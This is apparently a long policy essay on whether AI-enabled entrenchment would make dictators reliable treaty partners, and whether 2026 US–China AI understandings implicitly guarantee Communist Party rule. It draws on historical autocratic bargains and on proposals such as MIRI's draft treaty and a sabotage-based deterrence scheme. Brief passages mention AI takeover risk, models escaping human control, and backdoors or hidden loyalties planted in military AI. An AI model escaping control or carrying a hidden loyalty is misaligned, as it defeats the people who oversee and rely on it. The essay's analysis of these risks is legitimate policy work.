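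Autocracies in general also seem to prefer working with one another. Bochtler (2021), in *Authoritarian Member States of the UN*, looked at which countries jointly sponsored 14,995 draft resolutions in the UN General Assembly. Autocracies co-sponsored fewer drafts than democracies did, but when they did, they favoured other autocracies, particularly on subjects such as human rights. Tallberg and Vikberg, in *Autocratic and Democratic Clubs*, likewise argue that governments sort themselves into international organisations with others of their own type. But co-sponsoring a draft resolution is easy, so it shows little about whether a ruler would keep a promise that was damaging to keep.

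Treaty records provide stronger evidence. Civilian personal dictators sign more international agreements than democracies do, but are less likely to comply with them. Other kinds of autocracy sign and comply about as often as democracies. Governments of every kind are more willing to sign agreements with a personal dictator and less likely to comply with them, perhaps because they expect him to cheat.

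That pattern makes sense if a ruler who answers to nobody is freer both to make a deal and to break it. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) explains why such a ruler is freer to make one. In a democracy, voters tend to trust a peace deal more when a hardliner like Ronald Reagan makes it, because he would be unlikely to agree to it without good reason. A dictator has no voters to convince, so he can pursue peace with a rival if he wants it, and foreign leaders like dealing with him because he is keen to make peace. Goldfien's examples are Mikhail Gorbachev and Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president who made peace with Israel in 1979.

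Sadat also shows that an autocrat can abandon a bargain. In May 1971 he signed a 15-year friendship treaty with the Soviet Union. He expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers the following year, and in March 1976 he cancelled the treaty. No Egyptian institution had forced him to sign it or could make him keep it.

Goldfien does not claim that these men were free of all domestic danger. Soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, partly over the peace with Israel, and hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991. An entrenched ruler would have less reason to fear such people, so he could reconcile with an enemy even more boldly, but he could just as freely change his mind the next year.

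### Which type would AI produce?

AI entrenchment would probably produce regimes closer to personal dictatorship. In Perry's account, party regimes stay at peace with one another because each leader fears that his colleagues will remove him, and they fear that he will purge them. He therefore needs their support before he makes or abandons a major agreement. Getting it takes time, and foreign governments learn that this year's promise will probably still hold next year. If the army and police obeyed one man's machines, his colleagues could no longer threaten him, and he could abandon agreements without that delay.

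Personal rule can also grow without automated force. The Strategy Bridge's *Fewer Checks, More Balancing* argued in 2018 that Xi Jinping's move away from collective party leadership was already changing the risk of war.

A ruling committee could try to keep the advantages of party rule by splitting control of the machines, so that several members had to approve any order to the army. Weeks's work suggests that this would help only if foreigners could see that the leader was vulnerable. Western newspapers could follow Nikita Khrushchev's troubles with his colleagues in the early 1960s. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a committee's passwords still worked, or whether the leader had secretly installed a way around them.

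However, an entrenched ruler might not behave like Saddam Hussein. Perry cites figures showing that 69 per cent of personal dictators who lose office go into exile, go to prison or die, compared with fewer than 37 per cent of leaders of party regimes. A man facing those odds may grab what he can and gamble when he is in trouble. An entrenched ruler would have Saddam's freedom of action with much less fear of losing office, and no data set includes such a ruler. He would have more reason than today's personal dictators to value a long agreement, but fewer people around him to stop him breaking it on impulse.

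### What did Hitler and Stalin trade?

The post-war data also leave out the Nazi-Soviet pact, the most famous bargain between two dictators. On 23 August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union, whose governments had spent years denouncing each other, promised not to attack each other for ten years. A secret protocol divided much of eastern Europe between them, and within a month both had invaded Poland.

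Another secret protocol, signed on 28 September, came close to a regime guarantee. Each government agreed to suppress Polish agitation aimed at the other's territory and to tell the other how it was doing so. Moscow also stopped attacking fascism in its newspapers and withdrew *Alexander Nevsky*, a popular film about a medieval Russian victory over German knights.

The Soviet police handed over several hundred German and Austrian exiles to Germany, including communists who had fled from Hitler. One was Margarete Buber-Neumann, whose husband, a former leader of the German Communist Party, had already been shot by the Soviet authorities. They had sent her to a labour camp, and in February 1940 they took her to the bridge at Brest-Litovsk and gave her to the Gestapo, which sent her to the Ravensbrück concentration camp for five years. Neither ruler gave up much, because Hitler had crushed the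 communists at home years before and Stalin had no further use for these exiles.

Territory caused much more trouble. In the summer of 1940 the Soviet Union took a piece of Romania that the original protocol had not mentioned, which worried the Germans because they depended on Romanian oil. That November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, went to Berlin and pressed Soviet claims in Finland, Bulgaria and the Turkish straits. Hitler had wanted land in the east since the 1920s, and the defeat of France had freed most of his army. In December he ordered preparations for an invasion. It began on 22 June 1941, 22 months after the pact, while Soviet trains were still delivering grain to Germany.

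A researcher counting events in early 1941 would have concluded that the bargain between Germany and the Soviet Union was holding, since they were at peace, trading heavily and returning each other's fugitives. Stalin concluded much the same and dismissed repeated warnings of a German attack. Returning fugitives was poor evidence that the larger bargain would last, because it required so little of either side that both could continue it while Germany prepared for war.

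Feeling safe at home did not make Hitler content either. In 1940 he was near the height of his popularity and faced no serious threat of revolt. An entrenched ruler with the same ambitions would be just as dangerous a partner, although a rival's nuclear weapons would probably stop him from invading.

### Why did two communist parties fall out?

China and the Soviet Union seemed to have much better prospects when they signed a 30-year alliance in February 1950. Both had communist governments, both feared the United States, and newspapers in both countries printed poems celebrating the friendship. According to Perry, relations soured in less than six years.

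A shared ideology made the quarrel worse, because communists believed there was one correct line and that some party had to define it. In February 1956 Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes and the cult around him without consulting Mao Zedong, who had a growing cult of his own. The denunciation implied that Mao's way of ruling was wrong too. Two years later Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a rush towards communism that suggested China might get there first, and Khrushchev belittled it. In 1960 Khrushchev withdrew more than a thousand Soviet experts from China. By 1963 the two parties were openly accusing each other of betraying Marxism.

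Each government's doctrine had come to threaten the other's rulers, who soon suspected direct subversion as well. In November 1964, three weeks after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him, a Chinese delegation came to Moscow to see whether relations could improve. At a reception, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a Chinese marshal that the Russians had got rid of Khrushchev and the Chinese should now get rid of Mao. Leonid Brezhnev, the new Soviet leader, said Malinovsky had been drunk, but the Chinese did not believe that was the whole explanation. Mao later purged his designated successor, Liu Shaoqi, whom the party denounced as "China's Khrushchev".

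Defenders of the statistics could reply that Mao had become a personal dictator by then, so the quarrel was no longer between two party regimes. That is a fair point, but it creates a problem for Perry's other example. He contrasts the short friendship of the 1950s with the good relations Russia and China have had since 2001, when they signed a treaty that included mutual non-interference. He credits their institutions for these good relations, yet Vladimir Putin's Russia is closer to a personal dictatorship than Khrushchev's Soviet Union was. It seems more likely that the two governments get on better because neither now claims to lead a worldwide movement that includes the other. They also have the same main rival.

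### Would AI make territorial quarrels less dangerous?

AI would probably do less to remove disputes over territory than any other cause of breakdown except a shift in power. A ruler who no longer feared revolution would have less need for friendly dictators next door. But he might want mines, power plants and chip factories even more than rulers do now, and drones would make it easier to fight for them.

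Cartel members that fought over land or clients would find it hard to leave one another's rulers alone, since great powers subvert each other much more once they are at war. Clients seem less dangerous than land, because Russia and China have recently let allies fall rather than fight the United States for them. But disputes over clients can still cause a war between neighbours. In 1979 China invaded Vietnam, a fellow communist state, after Vietnam overthrew China's client in Cambodia. The Soviet Union, Vietnam's ally, sent supplies but stayed out of the fighting.

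### Would ideology still divide them?

AI would probably weaken ideological rivalry. Mao and Khrushchev needed millions of officials and party members to believe that they spoke for communism, so a foreign communist who disagreed was dangerous. A ruler with obedient machines needs far fewer believers. He could ignore a remark like Malinovsky's if no marshal in his army could act on it.

The exception would be a ruler who used AI to preserve his doctrine after his death. The Sino-Soviet quarrel faded once the men who started it were gone, and Gorbachev went to Beijing in May 1989 to restore normal relations. If the men who started the quarrel had left AI systems in charge, it might have continued indefinitely.

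### What happens when a successor rejects the deal?

A new ruler can reverse a personal dictatorship's foreign policy within weeks. In January 1762 Empress Elizabeth of Russia died while her armies, allied with Austria, were close to defeating Prussia. Her heir, Peter III, admired the Prussian king and made peace. He returned everything Russia had conquered and offered Prussia an alliance, so Austria lost its most useful ally. That July his wife, Catherine, overthrew him. She dropped the alliance with Prussia but did not rejoin the war.

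Research on modern alliances finds the same weakness. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that autocracies became more likely to break their military alliances when a new leader depended on different groups for support than the last one did. In democracies, such a change made little difference. An essay in the Journal of Democracy argues that personal ties between rulers can bring quick gains but rarely produce lasting strategic relationships. Gulf monarchies had courted the Trump administration for years, but the war with Iran still took them by surprise and exposed them to Iranian retaliation.

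Some deals survive a change of ruler. Egypt's peace with Israel outlived Sadat, and even the Islamist president Mohamed Morsi kept it, partly because Egypt's army received American military aid and did not want another war. Perry expects party regimes to keep agreements because their new leaders are usually insiders who helped make or approve the old policy.

But an heir who controlled automated forces could ignore insiders who liked the old arrangement. A rival power that stood to lose a valuable guarantee would be tempted to help a friendly candidate, which would break the promise of non-interference it was trying to protect.

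### Do secure rulers still need enemies?

Some rulers break off good relations because hostility helps them at home, as it does in Orwell's superstates. The two Koreas show that talking to the enemy can help too. In July 1972 the South Korean dictator Park Chung-hee and North Korea's Kim Il Sung surprised their people with a joint statement promising an end to slander and armed provocations. In October Park declared martial law, dissolved parliament and began rewriting the constitution to let himself rule indefinitely. He said the country needed unity for its dialogue with the North. His government had told North Korean officials of this plan in advance. In December Kim adopted a new constitution that made him president.

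For a few months, North and South Korea came close to helping each other's rulers entrench themselves. But the North broke off the main talks in August 1973, and a year later a gunman whom Seoul linked to the North tried to shoot Park and killed his wife. Both governments went back to justifying repression by citing the threat from the other.

A ruler with loyal machines would have less use for such an enemy, since the machines would obey without a foreign threat, and he could safely be seen cooperating with a rival. Until the machines had replaced his human officers, though, a public guarantee from the enemy might weaken the fear that kept those officers loyal.

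## Do US–China AI agreements guarantee Communist Party rule?

The United States and China reached several understandings about AI in 2026. Their published statements on AI contain no promise to protect either country's rulers. But an agreement can protect rulers without mentioning them, for instance by giving each government a reason to want the other to stay in power.

### What did the two governments agree?

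During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's return visit to Washington in September, from tariff cuts to two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. Item 7 establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents.

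The American text is almost the same as the Chinese one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, and the main difference is that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's English version still uses "AI".

Neither version defines an "incident". Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

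The next exchange was due in November. That month the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and the channel would let either side warn the other promptly, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He described both the dialogue and the channel as new and announced no results. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place.

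Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview. One says humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the other says only that no "major military operation" should start without a human, which would let AI start smaller ones alone. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

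Even the stricter version would hardly restrict an entrenched ruler, because if he personally ordered his drones to attack, a human would have been involved. The old safeguard was that thousands of soldiers had to go along with an order, while the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, requires only one person to be involved. It also concerns military operations, so it may not cover police machines.

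### Does any text mention political systems?

None of the eight items on China's September list mentions political systems or non-interference. The closest thing to a promise about either is in the phrase both governments use for their whole relationship.

In May the United States and China agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described this as "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". China's September list has "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" and presents that wording as agreed by both sides. The addition of "respect" matters because Chinese officials have said what they want respected. In May the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the bottom line was that both sides must respect each other's "social systems and development paths", according to China's Ministry of Foreign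 Affairs. In Washington, Xi said more gently that the two countries' social systems were different and that relations would grow if both sides respected their differences, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reported.

Wang also asked for respect for "core interests". A 2011 Chinese government white paper includes the country's political system among these, so Beijing would read an American president's promise to respect China's core interests as a promise to respect Communist Party rule. The Obama administration made roughly that promise in a joint statement in November 2009, and later avoided the phrase.

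The two sides seem content to leave the meaning of their agreement open. Liu compares their accounts of the May summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Washington publicized deals while Beijing publicized a doctrine, which Liu calls a "mutually useful ambiguity". China's leaders can therefore tell their officials that America has accepted the Party, while the White House can tell Congress that it has promised no such acceptance.

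Richard Nixon's government and Mao's made a much clearer promise in the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, agreeing that countries should not interfere in each other's internal affairs, whatever their social systems. The two countries issued two more joint communiqués, in 1979 and 1982, and the 1982 one repeated the principle specifically for China and the United States. Wang's "bottom line" includes all three communiqués, so Beijing doesn't need an AI agreement to claim that Washington has promised non-interference.

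The promise has restrained the United States only a little. The CIA wound down its support for Tibetan guerrillas around the time of Nixon's visit, though the guerrillas had been achieving little anyway. But the United States imposed sanctions after the Tiananmen killings in 1989, and in 1996 it launched Radio Free Asia, which broadcast news that China censored. In 2024 Reuters reported, citing former officials, that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to use fake social media accounts to turn Chinese opinion against the government. An explicit pledge of non-interference did not prevent these actions, so the vaguer language of 2026 is unlikely to prevent much.

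### Three different commitments

People who say that a deal "legitimises" or "props up" the Communist Party may mean any of three things.

Accepting a government means dealing with whoever is in charge. The United States has recognised the People's Republic since 1979, and an agreement about AI incidents needs nothing more than that. Such an agreement has to bind whoever controls China's data centres.

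A promise not to overthrow a government goes further and covers the two lowest levels of guarantee described earlier (tacit restraint and a pledge of non-interference). In May 2022, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said Washington did not seek to transform China's political system. This was a policy statement rather than a promise, and a later administration could drop it, but it was more explicit about the Party's survival than anything in the 2026 texts on AI.

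The third is helping a government survive by supplying equipment, returning its critics or sending troops. The 2026 agreements on AI include no such help, though other US–China cooperation includes a little that might count. According to Xinhua, Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation on returning illegal immigrants had produced results. Most of those people were presumably ordinary migrants, but the American deportation flights to Iran show that a government can return dissidents without intending to.

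An arms agreement can lead to cooperation against a ruler's opponents. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after secret talks with Britain and the United States. The agreement brought the countries' intelligence services together, and three months later the CIA, with British help, seized the exiled opposition leader Abdel Hakim Belhaj and his pregnant wife in Asia and flew them to Gaddafi's prisons. Britain apologised in 2018. This cooperation did not save Gaddafi in 2011, when NATO bombed his forces and Belhaj, by then free, commanded rebels in Tripoli.

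### How could a safety agreement protect the Party anyway?

A government that relies on an agreement has reason to fear the collapse of its partner. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the training of AI models, American safety might depend on Chinese officials keeping track of every large cluster of chips. A revolution or civil war in China could put those clusters in the hands of people who had never agreed to the limits. American officials might then privately hope that the Party's police would defeat its opponents.

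Something like this happened in 1991, when for a few months President George H. W. Bush argued for the survival of the Soviet Union, a state his predecessors had opposed for forty years. On 31 July he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the START treaty in Moscow, which cut long-range nuclear weapons. The next day, in Kyiv, he warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism". He had several reasons, including a fear of ethnic war and the fact that nobody knew who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up.

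An agreement might also forbid the attacks that an entrenched ruler fears most. A promise not to tamper with each other's advanced AI would make sense as a safety measure, because a sabotaged model could do unpredictable damage. But if the Party used the same models and data centres to run its police, the promise would protect its policing too. The incident channel could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If American intelligence learned that Chinese officers had planted a backdoor in their own army's AI, it would have to decide whether that was an incident it ought to report. A warning might prevent an accident with nuclear weapons, but it would also expose the plotters.

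The largest possible guarantee would come from an agreement to divide future resources. In Forethought's model, discussed above, the two countries share nearly all of them, and later proposals would have AI systems enforce the split. If that enforcement worked, no outsider could ever take the Party's share, and if China's ruler also had loyal machines, no one inside the country could take it either.

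### What is "Plan A"?

Much of this worry concerns proposals known as Plan A. In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sorted possible responses to dangerous AI by how much political will they would need. Under Plan A, the most ambitious, the major powers would make a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race between them, then spread the riskiest stage of AI development over perhaps ten years while spending heavily on safety and security. Under his less ambitious plans, one government or company would use a shorter lead to do what safety work it can.

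Plan A in this form is meant to keep AI systems under human control, and it doesn't have to divide up the universe. But two powers that had slowed down together would still have to decide what each could do with superintelligence once it was safe. The simplest answer is to let each do as it likes with its own share of the universe. Critics object to the power this could give China's ruler. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵² human lives, most of them as digital minds. If China received a share in proportion to its present population, about 17 per cent, its ruler could have unlimited power over more than 10⁵¹ people. An even split would give him about three times as many. He might treat them well, but nobody could stop him if he did not.

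The critics also admit that they have no clearly better plan, because the pressures that push countries to race would remain without the deal.

How bad this would be depends partly on who receives a share under the deal. A later and freer Chinese government could inherit a share given to China. But if the share went to whoever held certain passwords on the day of signing, and AI systems then upheld that person's title, the deal would be a stronger regime guarantee than any in history. Negotiators could also attach conditions, such as a ban on torture or a right for anyone to leave. A right to leave seems especially valuable because it would work even for people whom no foreign inspector met. But somebody would have to enforce these conditions inside the ruler's territory, and he would probably see that as the interference he had signed the deal to prevent. Demanding them could wreck an agreement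 that both sides needed for their safety.

### Two proposals compared

Two detailed proposals from 2025 show how much an agreement's design could matter to a ruling party. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They might begin with spying and covert tampering, then move to cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. The paper argues that great powers already face roughly this situation and that governments should make it more stable.

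The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of more capable general AI until it could proceed safely.

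| Subject | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | MIRI's draft treaty | What it means for an entrenched ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI | Rivals sabotage any bid for dominance | A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and monitoring of those above 10²² | In both, no foreign power gets AI strong enough to remove him |
| Attacks on his AI | A standing threat | A last resort against states that endanger the ban | He is safer under the treaty, if he complies |
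| Chips | Governments track them to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors | Owners must move all but the smallest clusters into monitored sites | His opponents can't secretly build strong AI either |
| Researchers | Tighter security against insiders | A ban on some research, with interviews and protection for whistleblowers | He gets a reason to watch engineers, but under the treaty some may talk to foreigners |
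| AI already in use | No general limit on police use | Mostly still allowed | He keeps his surveillance |

Both proposals would protect a ruling party from a rival state's superintelligence, though neither includes a promise to protect the party in general. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the fear that a state with superintelligence could disarm or destroy all the others. If their deterrent works, neither the Communist Party nor the American government needs to fear being overthrown by the other's superintelligence.

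US–China AI agreements would give the Party much less security against subversion. To sabotage a Chinese AI project, American agents would have to get into its networks and recruit its engineers, which are also the first steps in turning a ruler's machines against him. Chinese counter-intelligence could not easily tell whether the agents were planning sabotage or subversion. Deterrence based on the threat of sabotage would therefore preserve one of the few remaining threats to an entrenched ruler, and he might respond by guarding his engineers so closely that even genuine inspectors could not talk to them.

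MIRI's draft treaty would reassure a ruler more than deterrence would in the short run, but it could make it harder for him to entrench himself. A ruler who wants to replace his whole army with loyal machines probably needs better AI than anyone has now, and the treaty would stop him from building it. Monitoring would also bring foreigners close to his data centres. He would still have current models, though, and the best of them were already useful for surveillance and hacking by late 2026. A ruler might well prefer the treaty while he was behind in AI, and deterrence if he expected to be the one doing the sabotage.

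### The Soviet precedent

Defenders of agreements reply that arms control did not save the Soviet Union. Washington and Moscow signed major nuclear treaties in 1972, 1987 and 1991, but the Soviet state collapsed less than five months after Bush's speech in Kyiv. More than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence that December, despite Bush's advice.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is an even better example, because it looked much more like a regime guarantee. Thirty-five governments, including the American and Soviet ones, promised to respect one another's borders and not to intervene in one another's internal affairs. Many émigrés from eastern Europe thought the West had abandoned them. But the governments also promised to respect human rights, and in May 1976 Soviet dissidents formed a group in Moscow to record how their government was breaking that promise. Similar groups followed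 elsewhere. The police had arrested or exiled most of the Moscow group by 1982, so the promise did not protect the people who relied on it, but it gave foreign governments a standard to cite. Western radio stations kept broadcasting throughout.

Arms control may have helped to end Communist rule in the Soviet Union. A leader who was less afraid of attack had less reason to keep his country on a war footing, and Gorbachev eased repression in the same years that he cut missiles. If Caplan is right that rulers use the fear of foreign enemies to justify repression, an agreement that reduces that fear also makes repression harder to justify.

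The US–Soviet missile treaties are good evidence that signing treaties with a dictatorship does not by itself preserve it, but they are a weak guide to treaties that protect the dictator's means of enforcement. Missiles played no part in surveillance or arrests, so limiting them did not affect how the Soviet government controlled its population. An AI-entrenched state would rely on AI for that control, and an agreement to protect AI from sabotage would therefore help protect it. The Soviet Union also fell because officials and soldiers would not fight for it, a weakness that loyal machines would remove.

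### Can an agreement leave criticism free?

Negotiators could avoid much of the danger by keeping agreements narrow. An agreement can cover models that escape human control, attacks on nuclear command systems and help with making biological weapons, and state that it doesn't restrict journalism, broadcasting or aid to civil society. The September texts could develop in that direction.

The first test of whether a US–China AI agreement protects Party rule will be how it defines an incident. China and Russia's 2015 agreement on information security treats the spread of politically harmful information as a threat, alongside hacking, and China now wants the UN cybercrime treaty to cover false information made with AI. If Beijing persuaded Washington that an AI-written exposé of a Chinese leader was an incident, it could use the incident channel to ask for censorship. A channel limited to technical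 accidents and attacks would do little for the Party beyond making accidents less likely.

Washington can also weaken its criticism of China without any agreement. Radio Free Asia suspended news production at the end of October 2025 because the American government had stopped paying for it. Beijing gave nothing in return, so American budgets are worth watching as closely as summit documents for signs that foreign criticism of the Party is weakening.

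### What if the two countries refuse to agree?

Refusing agreements would not remove the Communist Party from power either. Both countries would keep racing to develop AI, with a greater risk that someone loses control of a system, starts a war, or wins so completely that no rival is left to bargain with. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover below 10 per cent under Plan A, and at nearly 50 per cent if leading companies mostly ignored the danger. These are one researcher's guesses, but few people who take the danger seriously think racing reduces it.

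Suppose the United States would have a 70 per cent chance of winning an AI race that avoided catastrophe, and the winner would control the whole future. A deal would split the future evenly with China but still carry a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. If America stays free and China does not, a deal leaves an average of 47.5 per cent of the future under free government (half of 95 per cent). The average for a race is 70 per cent multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so racing does better unless its risk of catastrophe is above about 32 per cent. By this rough calculation, the critics of Plan A have a defensible position even under fairly gloomy assumptions.

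But the calculation assumes that the United States would stay free if its government had total power. That might be less likely than if it still had a strong rival, because its leaders would control immensely powerful machines without having to fear a foreign competitor. If the chance of staying free were 60 per cent after total victory and 80 per cent after a deal, racing would be worse than a deal once the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 10 per cent.

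### Could an agreement protect an American ruler?

The same questions apply to the United States. A promise to respect "each other's" social systems covers both countries, and Beijing would keep it just as readily if the American system stopped being democratic. Suppose a president used AI to make himself impossible to remove, by controlling prosecutions, the army's automated forces and what voters saw. China could still make trouble for him by publishing stolen documents or helping his opponents, but it might promise not to as part of an agreement on AI security.

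A promise not to interfere in elections protects voters while those elections are free. Most Americans would be glad if foreign governments stopped hacking candidates and running fake accounts. Once a ruler can no longer lose, the same promise protects him instead, even if its wording hasn't changed. Chinese interference would still be a poor way to restore American democracy, and Beijing would be unlikely to have that aim.

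An American leader could also misuse an agreement at home. To enforce limits on AI, a government would have to know who owned large numbers of chips and how they used them. It could give permits to friendly companies and refuse them to others, or use secrecy rules to silence an engineer who had found a hidden loyalty in a military model. MIRI's treaty would give a president these powers for good reasons, and so would many purely national laws.

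The United States has protections that China lacks. Trump's term ends in January 2029, courts can block his orders, and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The 2026 understandings avoided a Senate vote because the two governments announced them in fact sheets, press reports and a television interview. As a result, the next president can easily abandon them, and Congress has had little chance to ask what else the two leaders promised each other.
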